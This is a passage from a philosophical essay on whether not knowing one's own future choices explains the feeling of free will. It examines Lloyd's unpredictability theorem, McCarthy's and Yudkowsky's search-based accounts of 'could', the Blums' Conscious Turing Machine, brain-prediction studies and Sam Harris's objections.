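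Lloyd adapts a theorem that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965 to show that any method that predicts every decision correctly must sometimes take longer than the deadline allows. Suppose a program could always fill in an entry of the new table within that entry's deadline. Contrary could then use the program to find the entry on the diagonal, reverse it, and still meet its own deadline, ignoring the moment it takes to turn a yes into a no. Contrary would therefore have a row in the new table, and its answer to the problem with its own number would have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

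Lloyd then considers deciders that can simulate any decider, including themselves. A similar argument shows that such a decider must sometimes fail to answer questions about what it will decide, and that if it has a deadline, it cannot answer all of them in time.

### What the proof leaves open

Lloyd's theorem rules out a single method that works for every decider and every problem, but it does not show that any particular choice is unpredictable. If one decider must settle one yes-or-no problem by a deadline, then either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will predict the decision correctly, and almost at once. This doesn't help someone who doesn't know which program to trust.

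The decisions a method must get wrong may also be very unusual. Contrary has to contain a copy of the method used to predict it, and the proof gives no reason to think that people choosing lunch are like that. Lloyd shows that no method will get every decision right, but he grants that some deciders may always be predictable and that better methods could fail less and less often.

He concludes that a decider with a deadline takes longer to simulate its own decision-making than to carry it out, but the proof shows only that predicting must *sometimes* take longer. Some deciders can be predicted faster than they decide. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, describe a machine that spends a very long time computing an enormous prime number, then discards it and prints nothing. Anyone who has seen how the machine works can predict its output immediately.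 Similarly, a committee member might read every file carefully but always vote with the chair. Her colleagues can predict her vote long before she finishes reading, and so could she if she noticed the pattern.

Lloyd gives an example from his own life. For years he and his wife had lunch at Josie's, a restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time and then order the same thing every time, chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order, but until he chose, he "felt that anything was possible" and felt strongly that he was exercising his free will.

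Lloyd tells the story to show that others can sometimes predict a choice that the chooser can't. But the theorem doesn't explain this difference, since it limits his wife's methods as much as his own. She could predict his order because she remembered what he usually ordered. Lloyd presumably remembered too, so he had the same evidence. Either he didn't think of it while he was reading the menu, or he thought of it and didn't regard the question as settled. He had only to remember his last few lunches, whereas the woman with the phone contracts has to do a sum to find the total.

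This weakens the ignorance account less than it may seem to. The account requires that when people feel free, they don't know what they will choose, whether or not they could have found out. The theorem would matter more for someone who made a point of predicting her own choices. It guarantees that no method will always succeed, however clever she is, but it allows her to succeed nearly always.

Ismael objects to Lloyd's argument on different grounds, calling it "rather peculiar" because the difficulty of predicting one's own decision has nothing to do with how long the calculation takes. Even if the diner could simulate herself quickly and reliably, she could still do the opposite of what the simulation predicted, and solving the halting problem would not change that. Ismael thinks a much better explanation of why people think they are free is that they can defy any prediction revealed to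 them and can decide without being bound by evidence about what they will decide.

She is right that the ability to defy a prediction doesn't depend on slow calculation. But at Josie's nobody had announced a prediction for Lloyd to defy. He didn't know what he would order, or at least hadn't used what he knew to work it out, and it seemed to him that he could order anything. The ability to defy predictions is more helpful in explaining why he might still have felt that way if his wife had told him what he was about to choose.

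### Whether a prediction has to copy the chooser

In his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram suggested more broadly that some systems allow no shortcuts, so anyone who wants to know what they will do has to work through every step. He called this *computational irreducibility*. Krumm and Müller contrast such systems with a gas planet, whose orbit astronomers can predict from Kepler's laws without following all its molecules. Wolfram's examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to a simple rule. For some rules, the only way to find the thousandth row seems to be to work out all the rows before it.

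Wolfram strongly suspected that the brain is irreducible in this way, and that this is "the ultimate origin of the apparent freedom of human will". His suggestion covers far more choices than Lloyd's theorem does, but he did not prove it or define irreducibility exactly, though others have since proposed a definition. Fink doubts that human deliberation is irreducible, except perhaps in unusual cases. If it were, deliberating would be the shortest possible way to find out what the deliberator will do, and most human capacities are not that perfect. Lloyd's orders at Josie's, for example, were certainly not irreducible.

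Selmer Bringsjord objected to Wolfram that a will can seem free without being free. The passage about apparent freedom offers only an explanation of why people *feel* free, so the objection does not count against it. Krumm and Müller, however, want an idea from computer science that bears on whether people really are free, and they argue that how fast a choice can be predicted is irrelevant to that question.

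Krumm and Müller imagine a cook called John Smith who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he thinks of his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan his apartment, including his brain and body, and put the data in a safe with a computer that simulates what will happen. If the computer is fast, they can show John before breakfast that it has predicted the omelette. If it is slow, they open the safe afterwards and show him that it reached the same result using only data from the night before. In both cases John may feel that his thoughts of his wife made no difference. Krumm and Müller argue that we should draw the same conclusion about his freedom in both cases, so it cannot matter how long the computer took.

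In Krumm and Müller's view, John can regard his thoughts of his wife as the source of his choice if every successful simulation has to contain something corresponding to them. They call this property *computational sourcehood*. If the computer found the answer by unrelated means, he has reason to worry that those thoughts weren't the source.

Krumm and Müller conjecture, but have not proved, that the property is typical. The conjecture concerns universal machines, which are computers that can reproduce the output of any other machine from a description of it. The universal machines in textbooks do this by imitating the other machine step by step, and they suspect that every universal machine has to do so for most of the machines it reproduces. The machine with the useless prime number is an exception.

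A more serious difficulty is defining what counts as a copy. Krumm and Müller first required that some simple procedure could read the original machine's state from the simulator's. They then considered a simulator that keeps most of its record of the original encrypted, which no simple procedure could read. But some fast procedures allow too much. One can read any machine's history from a clock that only counts, because the procedure does the simulation itself and uses the clock only to set the number of steps. Krumm and Müller finally propose that similar states of the original should correspond to similar states of the simulator, but they have no general definition of "similar".

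They may be right that the simulation's speed doesn't affect whether John is free, but it does affect whether he is ignorant of the outcome. If the simulation finishes after breakfast, John can't learn from it what he will cook, and several dishes may seem possible to him until he decides. If it finishes before breakfast and he sees the result, he is no longer ignorant in the same way. So an ignorance account has to take into account when the prediction arrives.

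The conjecture suggests one reason why people might find it hard to foresee difficult decisions. If the only reliable way for John to predict his breakfast is to go through the memories and feelings that will lead him to it, predicting the choice will be very much like making it. By the time he knew that he would make the omelette, he would normally have decided to. Like the woman with the phone contracts, he would have no separate calculation to do first. But this applies only to choices that have no shortcut, and Lloyd's wife could predict his choice without imagining him weighing the enchiladas.

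### Predicting a choice from the brain

An observer could also try to predict a choice from the chooser's brain activity. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues asked people in a brain scanner to press a left or a right button whenever they felt the urge. To time each decision, participants reported which of a series of letters was on a screen when they decided. A computer could predict which button they would press from activity in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex with about 60% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The predictive activity appeared about seven seconds before the reported decision. Since the scanner measures blood flow, which lags behind neural activity, the true interval may have been as long as ten seconds.

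Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded from single neurons in people with epilepsy, who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They pressed a button whenever they liked, then reported when they had first felt the urge to press it. The researchers could predict the decision to move with more than 80% accuracy 700 milliseconds before the reported urge, using 256 neurons in a region that helps prepare movements.

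In the scanner study, brain activity several seconds before the choice predicted which button a person would press, but only slightly better than chance, so it would give an observer a weak clue. The electrode study's predictions were much more accurate, but they showed only *that* a person was about to decide to move, less than a second beforehand. In both studies the choice was trivial, with nothing to deliberate about, and the timing depended on people's own reports of when they decided. Predicting a choice like John's breakfast from brain activity would be much harder.

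The arguments of Popper, MacKay and Lloyd do not rule out an observer who knows what a person will choose before that person does. Lloyd says that a decision remains open to the decider even if a neuroscientist has already predicted it correctly. Both teams made their predictions from recordings and did not tell participants what they had found before the participants acted. If a screen had shown each person a forecast several seconds in advance, someone with Major Hume's "cussedness" could have pressed the other button.

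## How choosing by search keeps several options open until the end

The way a diner chooses may explain why several dishes seem open to her. If she compares the dishes, she has to treat each one as something she could order until the comparison ends, even if a friend across the table already knows which one she will choose. Lloyd's theorem, which shows that no method can foresee every choice, doesn't explain why the dishes seem open to her.

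### A search with rough estimates

People seldom have time to examine every option properly. *Heuristic search* deals with this by using rough estimates to decide which options to examine first, and it can stop before examining them all. The diner can quickly make a rough guess at how much she would enjoy each dish from its name, its price and her memories of similar meals. To get a better estimate, she has to read the ingredients and imagine the meal, which takes longer.

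Suppose there are three dishes, pizza (A), pasta (B) and risotto (C), and her first estimates are 7, 6 and 5. At each step she considers the dish with the highest figure. If she hasn't examined it yet, she examines it and replaces the estimate with what she finds. If she has, she stops and orders it. Bold figures in the table are those she found by examining a dish.

| Stage | A | B | C | Next step |
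|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 6 | 5 | A leads, so she examines A |
| After examining A | **4** | 6 | 5 | B leads, so she examines B |
| After examining B | **4** | **3** | 5 | C leads, so she examines C |
| After examining C | **4** | **3** | **6** | C leads and she has examined it, so she orders C |

Every step follows a fixed rule, and she would order the risotto again if she repeated the search with the same figures. But nobody could have predicted this result from her first estimates. The pizza looked best at first, and the pasta looked best after the first step. Once she has examined the pasta, she can rule it out, because the pizza has a higher figure that won't change. The pizza remains an option until the last step, and she would have ordered it if the risotto had turned out to be worth 3.

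Now suppose her first estimate for the risotto is 2, perhaps because she once had a bad one. She examines the pizza and the pasta as before. The pizza then has the highest estimate, 4, and she has already examined it, so she orders it. She never examines the risotto, which she would have enjoyed more than either.

Like John Smith with his breakfast, she couldn't predict her order without in effect choosing it, because she would have to examine the dishes to find the figures.

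### McCarthy's two formulas

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, thought that a process like this is the core of human free will. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002), which he went on revising until 2005, he expressed it in situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about actions. In this language, Result(a, s) stands for the situation that would follow if action *a* took place in situation *s*. A theory of results covers many actions and leaves open which of them will take place, so McCarthy calls it non-deterministic. He then adds two formulas about an actor with two possible actions, a1 and a2:

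```
(1)  Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a1, a2, s), s), s)

(2)  Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) =
         if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s))
         then a1 else a2
```

The first formula means that the actor does whatever he chooses. The second means that he chooses a1 if he prefers the situation it would lead to, and a2 otherwise. In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" can end up with two million dollars by one action or one million by another, and he always prefers to be richer. It follows that he takes the first action, but deriving this requires working out both results, including the situation with one million dollars that never comes about. The whole theory is deterministic, but it uses the non-deterministic theory as one of its parts.

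McCarthy traces the sensation of free will to two facts about this mechanism. It computes with a theory that leaves several actions open, and people can introspect on the stage at which it has identified their options. Neither fact requires the actor to be in doubt, so McCarthy does not strictly explain the sensation by ignorance. Greedy John has an easy decision, but on McCarthy's explanation he could still have the sensation, as long as he was aware of having two options.

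Ignorance plays a larger part in an earlier paper, McCarthy (2000), which considers a program that decides what to do by reasoning. He argues that because the program hasn't yet computed what it will do, it is right to treat itself as able to do anything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve. He defines this sense of "can" for machines made of parts that send each other signals. A part can bring about a result if, with its output wire cut and signals fed in by hand, some sequence of signals would produce that result in the rest of the machine. In his example, one part sends the number 2 to a counter that stands at 0 and can never go down, so the counter jumps to 2. If the part had sent 1, the counter would have gone to 1. The part can therefore make the counter show 1, although it never will, and both are true even though the whole machine is deterministic.

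McCarthy also contrasts two tic-tac-toe programs. One considers the available moves and where they would lead, while the other looks up each position in a table that lists the move to make. They could play identically, but only the first has what he calls simple deterministic free will. Whether something chooses by search therefore depends on its internal structure, which its behaviour may not reveal. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built chess programs that use lookup tables for endgames with five or fewer pieces. McCarthy adds that training and practice often make people more like the second program, since they stop comparing consequences and react automatically.

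Behaviour can still provide evidence. McCarthy proposed an experiment in which an ape moves a lever left or right and a prize then bounces off six baffles in turn. The experimenter sets each baffle to deflect the prize one way or the other, so there are 64 arrangements. If the ape practised on half of them and could then win the prize in the other half with no more practice, McCarthy thinks this would be good evidence that it was following the prize in its mind and had not simply memorized what to do.

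A lookup table with a single entry, chile rellenos, would have produced the same orders that Lloyd made at Josie's, and his wife in effect used such a table to predict them. But Lloyd spent a long time reading the menu. If he was comparing the dishes, the enchiladas were among his options every time, even though he always chose the chile rellenos. This would explain why anything seemed possible to him, which his theorem does not explain.

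### "Could" as a label for reachable options

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, describes in more detail what the feeling consists of. In *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008), he starts from a simple planning program. It has a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, and it keeps a growing collection of states it has found a way to reach. If it starts in San Jose and finds a way to drive to San Francisco, and another from there to Berkeley, it adds Berkeley to the collection. A *reachable option* is one that the planning process has marked as something it could bring about by acting. The program marks its actions as reachable from the start, because otherwise it would have nothing to search. It then marks what those actions would lead to. For example, you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, so you can break the window.

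Yudkowsky thinks that the human brain has an instinctive planner of this kind, and that the mark feels from the inside like being able to do the marked action whenever one wants. The planner has to consider several actions in turn, supposing that it takes each one and working out what would follow. All but one of these suppositions will be false, and the planner cannot know which one is true until it has finished. Blum and Blum (2022) similarly describe a model machine that "rightly" feels free while it evaluates alternatives, until it commits to one.

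On this account, "I could jump off the cliff" can be true even if the person's brain makes it physically impossible that she will. The sentence means that she would succeed if she chose to jump, and it is only her choosing to jump that is impossible. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from the "could" in "I could have a heart attack at any moment", which only gives the event some probability and doesn't mean that the speaker could have one whenever she liked. Not knowing the outcome accounts, by itself, only for this second sense of "could". The diner who feels that she could order either dish also feels that she would succeed if she chose to.

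In *The Ultimate Source* (2008), written a day later, Yudkowsky combines the two and gives three conditions for the sensation of freedom:

- the person believes that she can carry out each of several actions without interference;
- she does not yet know which of them she will take;
- she is in the process of judging their consequences by her emotions and morals.

He adds that the sensation can be absent in a jail cell, or when a decision is so forced that the person never notices any uncertainty about it. He regards the sensation as generally accurate, because the conditions usually hold when people have it, but he rejects the interpretation that the chooser is the ultimate and only source of her actions.

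Yudkowsky explains that interpretation differently, without appealing to ignorance of the outcome. Someone who has just run into a burning orphanage to save a child may consider each of her motives and find that none of them forced her. For example, her sympathy for children would not have made her go in if she had needed to run next door to prevent a nuclear war. She concludes that something beyond all her motives made the choice. Yudkowsky compares this to reasoning that the neurons in a brain cannot together control a choice because no single neuron could control it against all the others. Kissel similarly suggests that people treat the limited pull of their reasons as evidence about causes, but the mistake Yudkowsky describes is to assume that what is true of each motive separately is true of all of them combined.

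Yudkowsky's conditions concern a choice that someone is still making, but the diner may also think afterwards, when she knows exactly what she ordered, that she could have ordered something else. Yudkowsky had left free will as an exercise for his readers, and *Solution to the free will homework problem* is one discussion group's attempt. The group proposes that a person answers "Could I have eaten something different for breakfast?" by looking for a possible history in which she did, one that fits everything she knows except that it didn't happen. She finds one easily because the part of her mind that reasons about herself has no access to her exact decision procedure, so as far as she knows, it could have produced another breakfast. The group calls the solution incomplete, and one of their questions is about a case it doesn't settle. People can be sure that they would never have burned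 their money instead of spending it, even if they know nothing about the procedure, and the proposal doesn't make clear whether they "could have".

### How people search in practice

Unlike the diner with a menu, people usually have to think of the options themselves. Dracheva and Phillips studied how they do this in *Naturalistic action sampling as foraging in the option space* (2025). They gave each of 134 people three everyday predicaments from a set of six, with three minutes per predicament to list as many possible actions as they could. In one predicament, Josh's car breaks down on the highway while he is on his way to catch a flight. One participant's suggestions included calling an Uber, calling the highway patrol to tow the car, and hitch-hiking.

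Dracheva and Phillips expected people to search for options as animals search for food that grows in patches, with many short moves and an occasional long one. The time gaps between successive options were mostly short, with a few much longer ones. The evidence is weaker for a Lévy distribution, the exact pattern they predicted. Another long-tailed curve fitted the gaps better in five of the six predicaments, and they had discarded all gaps longer than 14.58 seconds, nearly a tenth of the data, which removed part of the tail they were studying. They also measured how much successive options differed in meaning, and in four predicaments the results fell outside the range they expected. People produced only about ten options per predicament, so the analysis pools everyone's answers and may not describe how any one person searches.

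Although the study is about listing options rather than choosing one, it suggests that people search for options as well as among them. This limits which options can seem open. If Josh never thinks of hitch-hiking, it is not among the things he feels he could do, however easy it would be.

In *Neurocognitive free will* (2019), the psychologist Thomas Hills reviews evidence that people and other animals also search among alternatives in their heads. Studies of memory suggest that only one idea enters consciousness at a time. Some of the clearest evidence comes from animals at a fork in their path. Cells in the hippocampus that are active when an animal is in a particular place become active in sequence, as if it were already moving along one of the routes. A brain area associated with reward then becomes active in proportion to the rewards the animal has found along that route before. The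 animal can run through several routes this way, much as the diner examines one dish after another. As it gets to know the place, it searches like this less often and increasingly takes the routes it favours.

Hills thinks people can become more or less unpredictable as needed. Unpredictability helps when nobody knows where a solution lies and there is no time to try everything, and when an opponent would exploit a habit, as a goalkeeper would if a striker always shot to the left. Hills cites experiments in which people had to produce random sequences of numbers. Their sequences became more predictable when they had to do a demanding memory task at the same time, and he concludes that effortful conscious control helps to produce the unpredictability.

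A little unpredictability in the worked search could change the diner's choice. Suppose the first risotto she remembers is a good one on some evenings, making her estimate 5, and the bad one on others, making her estimate 2. She will then order risotto on some evenings and pizza on others, though neither the dishes nor her tastes have changed, and she can't tell from her past orders which she will choose tonight. Hills leaves open whether any of this variation is truly random, since deterministic noise would work equally well for most purposes. The diner didn't know what she would order even when her estimates were fixed, so her uncertainty doesn't depend on this variation.

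At the end of the article, Hills remarks that the feeling of freedom must come partly from not knowing what we are going to do, and he credits Velleman with the idea. But Velleman bases his explanation on people's license to announce either choice truthfully, not simply on their ignorance. Hills gives no separate argument for the role of ignorance.

Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, argues that people searching for what to do have to work out how much each consideration should count, as well as fill in missing figures. *Undetermined* (2025) is his reply to the biologist Robert Sapolsky, who thinks that our brains, as our history has shaped them, settle what we will do in any situation. Mitchell objects that nobody could fix these weights in advance, because the possible combinations of circumstances are effectively infinite. He compares the brain to a legal system,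 which needs judges because no constitution, set of laws and body of precedent would be enough to calculate the right sentence for every offender. Habits are enough in familiar situations, but in new ones people have to work out what matters as they go, with rough estimates and limited time, and sometimes they just have to pick.

The diner may likewise have to decide how much price should count against taste, and halfway through she may remember that her employer is paying. The figures in the table would then change for reasons that have nothing to do with the food. This makes her order harder to foresee but not undetermined, because a fixed rule could also settle how the weights change with the circumstances. Mitchell rejects determinism on separate grounds, arguing that the brain's components are noisy and that nothing forces the noise to cancel out. If he is right, people who feel that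 nothing yet settles their choice may be correct, in which case there is no illusion for ignorance to explain.

### The argument in premises

McCarthy's and Yudkowsky's accounts suggest the following argument, although neither of them sets it out in these steps.

1. People make choices by searching among options.
2. A search has to represent several options as available, including those that the chooser will not take.
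3. Nothing in the search represents the result until the search ends.
4. What the search represents in this way seems to the chooser to be a feature of the world, and not of her own thinking.
5. So, until she has chosen, her choice seems to her undetermined.

People choose by searching only some of the time. McCarthy thinks that much human action is a direct reaction to the situation, and the physicist Carlo Rovelli, in *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), describes human choices as a variable mixture of rational analysis, spontaneous instinct and the brain's arbitration between drives. This barely weakens the argument, since people don't seem to feel much freedom in what they do automatically, such as crossing a road while deep in conversation.

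A chess program that chooses by search has a record of moves it will not make, while one that uses a table doesn't need such a record. The philosopher Christian List points out in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025) that one can describe a chess computer without mentioning choice, as a system that goes from each position to exactly one next position. He concludes that ascribing free will to it would be an over-interpretation. His description might raise doubt that a search must represent several options as available, but the argument needs only the weaker claim that a searching program has this record, which is true however we describe the program.

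Premise 3 covers only the search, not everything the chooser knows. Before the diner finishes her comparison, she may remember what she always orders, or a friend may tell her what she is about to order. The premise's narrow scope makes it easy to accept, but it also means that a chooser can know the outcome before she finishes searching.

### Whether the options seem to be out in the world

The explanation depends mostly on the claim that representations of options seem to be features of the world. Yudkowsky supports this claim by comparing possibility with probability. A coin that has landed under someone's hand is already heads or tails, but people easily think of the fifty per cent chance as a property of the coin. He thinks possibility is similar. Three apples on a table are an arrangement of matter, and it is hard to say what else about that matter would make it true that there *could*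 be four. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger makes a more general claim in his *Precis of Being No One*, that conscious experience presents a model of reality which the system that produces it cannot recognize as a model. If that is true of the diner's map of her options, the options will seem to her to be part of the world.

But people do recognize many of their representations as their own. When the diner imagines the risotto, she doesn't think that there is a plate in front of her. Metzinger's theory allows for this. *What is transparency?* describes his contrast between transparent states, which give access only to what they represent, and opaque ones, which give a person access to information as something her mind has processed. Deliberate imagining seems to be a clear case of opacity, and choosing involves a great deal of imagining. The abstract also questions whether this is a single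 contrast, and lists searching and a sense of incompleteness among other ways of being sensitive to one's own processing. A chooser might therefore experience her search as a search, and know that its gaps are gaps in her thinking.

A defender can reply that the diner experiences the meal as imagined but her ability to order it as real. While she pictures the risotto, it seems to her a plain fact about the menu, the waiter and herself that she could have it. This reply seems right, and in this case she really could have it, since the waiter would bring the risotto if she asked.

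A search that isn't a choice is a harder case for the premise. Someone who has lost her keys may think they could be in the kitchen, the car or her coat, and she looks in the most likely place first. Like the diner's search, hers represents several possibilities and contains no result until the end. If representations of possibilities always seemed to be features of the world, it would seem to her that the keys were in no definite place, but it doesn't.

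The best reply is that the diner's search produces her order, whereas looking for the keys doesn't put them anywhere. Rovelli makes the same point about a deterministic laptop that plays chess. There is only one move it can make, so in one sense the future already contains that move. In another sense nothing determines the move until the laptop computes it, because the calculation determines it. Rovelli thinks that when we call the future open, we mean that it depends on us, and for a deliberating agent it really does. We don't mean merely that we don't know it, since a fixed future could be unknown too. He also remarks that we constantly mistake our own perspective for an absolute one, which would explain how a chooser could go from "this depends on my deliberation" to "nothing settles this".

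This reply changes the argument. The diner and the woman with the keys are equally ignorant, and the difference between them is now that the outcome depends on the diner's search. Even this may not be enough to make a choice seem undetermined. The woman comparing two phone contracts doesn't know which one she will take, her choice depends on her sum, and she could sign either. But she would probably agree that the charges already settle what she will choose, if she adds them up correctly and keeps to her resolution. The diner, unlike her, has no fixed standard to apply. She may, as Mitchell says, have to work out how much each consideration matters to her, and perhaps a choice seems undetermined only when the chooser has to do this.

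The argument also has a logical gap. The search doesn't represent its result, but it doesn't follow that the search represents the result as undetermined. The diner has no idea how many chairs are in the kitchen, yet their number doesn't seem indefinite to her. Horgan's distinction applies here, since not experiencing a choice as determined is different from experiencing it as not determined. A defender can narrow the gap by pointing to the stopping rule, which the diner can apply only if she keeps track of whether she has examined the leading dish. So the search does contain something that amounts to "not settled yet", and if this seemed to her to be a feature of the world, her choice would seem unsettled. But it correctly records only that her deliberation hasn't settled the matter. To conclude that nothing else has settled it, she would have to assume that nothing else could. Nothing in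 the search supplies this assumption, which resembles the one about introspection in Nichols's argument.

On List's view, there may be no mistake to explain. He argues that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. If we describe the diner only by her first estimates and her rule, she might order any of the three dishes, depending on what she finds when she examines them. Only one order is possible if we add everything about her brain and the kitchen, and determinism is true. List holds that the first kind of possibility matters for free will, provided that the best explanation of her behaviour treats her as an agent with a choice. An incompatibilist will answer that the first description leaves out what settles her order. Either way, the diner's sense that she could order any of the dishes is accurate on the first description, but that description doesn't support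 a sense that nothing settles her order.

There is also little evidence that options seem to be out in the world. McCarthy and Yudkowsky rely on what a planner needs and on what choosing feels like to them, and Nahmias and colleagues have warned that theorists easily find their own theories when they introspect. The surveys in which people described their experience as conflicting with determinism fit both the premise and Nichols's explanation.

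McCarthy's two tic-tac-toe programs suggest a more direct test. Some people could play by working out their moves, while others followed a printed table. The second group would not know their next move either until they looked up the position. If they felt no less free than the first group, the feeling of freedom could not depend on search. If they felt markedly less free, not knowing their next move could not be enough to produce that feeling.

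## Whether not knowing the outcome is enough to feel free

People fail to foresee much of what they are about to do, feel and think, and most of it doesn't seem to be up to them. Ignorance accounts can allow for this if ignorance is only one ingredient of the feeling of freedom, as it is for the philosophers Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan, whom Fernandes cites. One way to look for the other ingredients is to examine cases in which people neither know an outcome nor feel free about it, and ask what is missing.

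### Sneezes, moods, thoughts and sums

A woman with a cold doesn't know when she will next sneeze, but sneezing doesn't feel like a free choice. She has little control over it, since deciding to sneeze won't make her sneeze and deciding not to will rarely stop her. She feels free once she has some control. If she feels a sneeze coming during a concert, she can press a finger under her nose or hurry out of the hall. That choice seems up to her, though she may be no better at predicting it than at predicting the sneeze.

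A person can know the possible outcomes, prefer one of them and not know which will happen, and still not feel free. For example, she may know that she could wake up cheerful or gloomy tomorrow, and prefer to be cheerful, but she can't become cheerful just by choosing to. She can go to bed early or arrange to see a friend, and she feels free in doing these things because she believes she will succeed if she tries. To feel free about her mood, she would also have to believe that choosing a mood would produce it.

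Her next thought comes from her own mind, but she can't choose it because she has no options. To choose between thinking of her sister's birthday and thinking of the dentist, she would have to think of both, and by then it is too late to choose which to think of. Once she has had a few thoughts, she can keep her mind on the birthday, reject the first present that occurs to her and wait for a better one. These decisions seem up to her because she now has something to choose between.

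A long multiplication is the case most like a choice. Someone working out 47 times 68 in her head does the calculation on purpose, doesn't know the result until the end, and may have no quicker way of finding it. The woman with the two phone contracts is in the same position with her charges, and both contracts seem open to her. But nobody feels that 47 times 68 could be either 3,096 or 3,196, depending on what they decide, and nobody doing the sum compares the possible answers by how much they would like them. The product was 3,196 before the calculation started, whereas the diner's order wouldn't exist if the diner hadn't decided on one.

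She thinks of forgetting to carry a digit as a mistake she might make, not as one of her options, even though this possibility might make the figure she arrives at seem to depend on her.

Someone who defends the ignorance explanation could reply that none of these outcomes is a choice, and that only ignorance of one's own choices matters. But consider a wedding guest who ticked either beef or fish on a reply card in March and has forgotten which by June. She chose freely and doesn't know what she chose, yet neither dish seems open to her as the waiter approaches with her plate. The defender can answer that the ignorance must concern a choice she has yet to make. This excludes the wedding guest, but the defender has then conceded that facing a choice partly explains the feeling of freedom, and facing a choice ordinarily means having options, being able to take them and weighing them up.

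### Lloyd's explanation and the Blums' objection

Lloyd comes closest to treating ignorance as sufficient, because he traces our impression of free will to the unpredictability of our own decisions. Sneezes and moods aren't counterexamples, since they aren't decisions. Mental arithmetic is a harder case for him, because his proof concerns yes-or-no questions, and "Is 47 times 68 more than 3,200?" is one. Someone working it out in her head can't tell whether she will answer yes or no until she has done most of the work, but she doesn't feel that her answer is up to her. Lloyd could object that his theorem doesn't show that her particular answer is unpredictable, but it doesn't show that about a particular lunch order either.

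When Lloyd describes choosing from a menu, he writes "I and only I decide what I will order" before adding that even he doesn't know what he will choose until he decides. The first claim is about the source of the choice, and his failure to foresee the choice doesn't explain why that claim seems true to him. He also remarks that once we have set a train of thought in motion, we don't know where it leads until we get there, which is equally true when we do a sum or daydream.

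In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will*, Blum and Blum (2022) explicitly reject Lloyd's explanation. They agree with him that nobody knows a final decision until it is made, but they think the feeling of free will comes from recognizing that one has choices and that further deliberation can change one's decision.

The Blums explain this with their model of the mind, the Conscious Turing Machine. Its long-term memory consists of many independent processors, which compete to get their contributions into a short-term memory. The winning contribution is broadcast to all the processors at once, and they call the content of this broadcast a conscious thought. Processors can also send one another messages directly, but these remain unconscious.

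Suppose the machine is playing chess and different processors favour different moves. A processor with an overall view of the game wins the competition and tells all the others that there are several possible moves and that the decision deserves a careful look. Other processors respond with suggestions, questions and comments, some of which win the competition in turn. From when it starts evaluating the moves until it settles on one, the machine "sees itself as free to make whichever move it reckons best".

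The Blums changed their definition of the feeling slightly between papers. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) defines it as the conscious *knowledge* that one can work out the consequences of different actions, as far as time and information allow, and choose the one that best suits one's goals. The 2022 paper defines it as the conscious *thinking* that goes on while one does this. A diner could have the knowledge before she opens the menu, or while ordering a dish she chose the day before, but she does the thinking only while she is deciding. Neither definition mentions not knowing the outcome.

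Both definitions correctly exclude the multiplication, because the machine would be calculating consciously but wouldn't be calculating the consequences of its possible actions in order to choose among them. They also exclude the next thought, because the machine can't consciously compare thoughts that no processor has yet broadcast.

But the Blums include ignorance among the things that generate the feeling. The machine knows that it has choices and can evaluate them, and it "has ignorance as well". It is conscious only of what its processors have broadcast. It doesn't know which suggestions lost the competition or what the processors sent one another directly, so a decision can seem to come from nowhere. This is ignorance of what causes a decision rather than of what the decision will be, which puts the Blums closer to Spinoza and Nichols than to Lloyd.

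It isn't clear why the Blums need the machine to be ignorant of the causes of its decisions. A version of the machine that broadcast everything could explain each of its moves in full. It would still recognize that it had several moves to choose from and compare their consequences, so by either definition it would have the feeling of free will. Perhaps the ignorance is meant to explain why the decision also seems to have no sufficient cause, but that is a separate impression. The Blums add that although the machine doesn't know how it reached a decision, it does know that the decision "came from inside itself", and this seems to better explain why it takes credit for the decision.

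### Harris and the next thought

Sam Harris, a neuroscientist and writer who denies that anyone has free will, thinks that noticing our ignorance of our own future choices should *weaken* the feeling of freedom. In a 2021 podcast episode, *Final Thoughts on Free Will*, he asks listeners to think of a film. A listener may know *The Wizard of Oz* well, but she couldn't have picked it if it didn't come to mind, and she had no control over whether it did. The films she did think of simply appeared, as any other thought does.

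In *The Marionette's Lament* (2014), an open letter to Daniel Dennett, Harris describes the ordinary sense of free will as a moment-to-moment experience of being the conscious source of one's thoughts and actions. He contrasts this experience with a theory of how minds work. Someone can hold the theory that unconscious causes drive her behaviour and are part of her, whatever is discovered about those causes. But she experiences only a few of the things going on in her brain. Harris argues that if events she couldn't see, feel or anticipate determine what she thinks, her sense of autonomy comes under pressure as soon as she notices this. He claims that "the illusion of free will disappears" for anyone who really pays attention, though he admits that this is difficult. In his book *Free Will*, quoted in Maden's *Why You Probably Don't Have Free Will* (2019), he says that the phrase "free will"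 describes what it feels like to identify with certain mental states as they arise.

Harris and Lloyd draw opposite conclusions from what looks like the same fact. Lloyd feels that anything is possible when he doesn't yet know what he will order, whereas Harris feels less free when he reflects that he doesn't know what he will think until he thinks it. If not knowing the outcome produced the feeling of freedom, paying attention to that ignorance shouldn't make the feeling go away.

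Lloyd and Harris conflict less than they seem to, because they describe ignorance of different things. Lloyd doesn't know which of the several dishes in front of him he will take. Harris's point is that people don't know which options will occur to them, or why one of those options will appeal to them more than another. This second kind of ignorance could well make a choice seem less one's own. That also fits Nichols's explanation of why choices seem undetermined, which implies that noticing how much introspection misses should weaken the impression.

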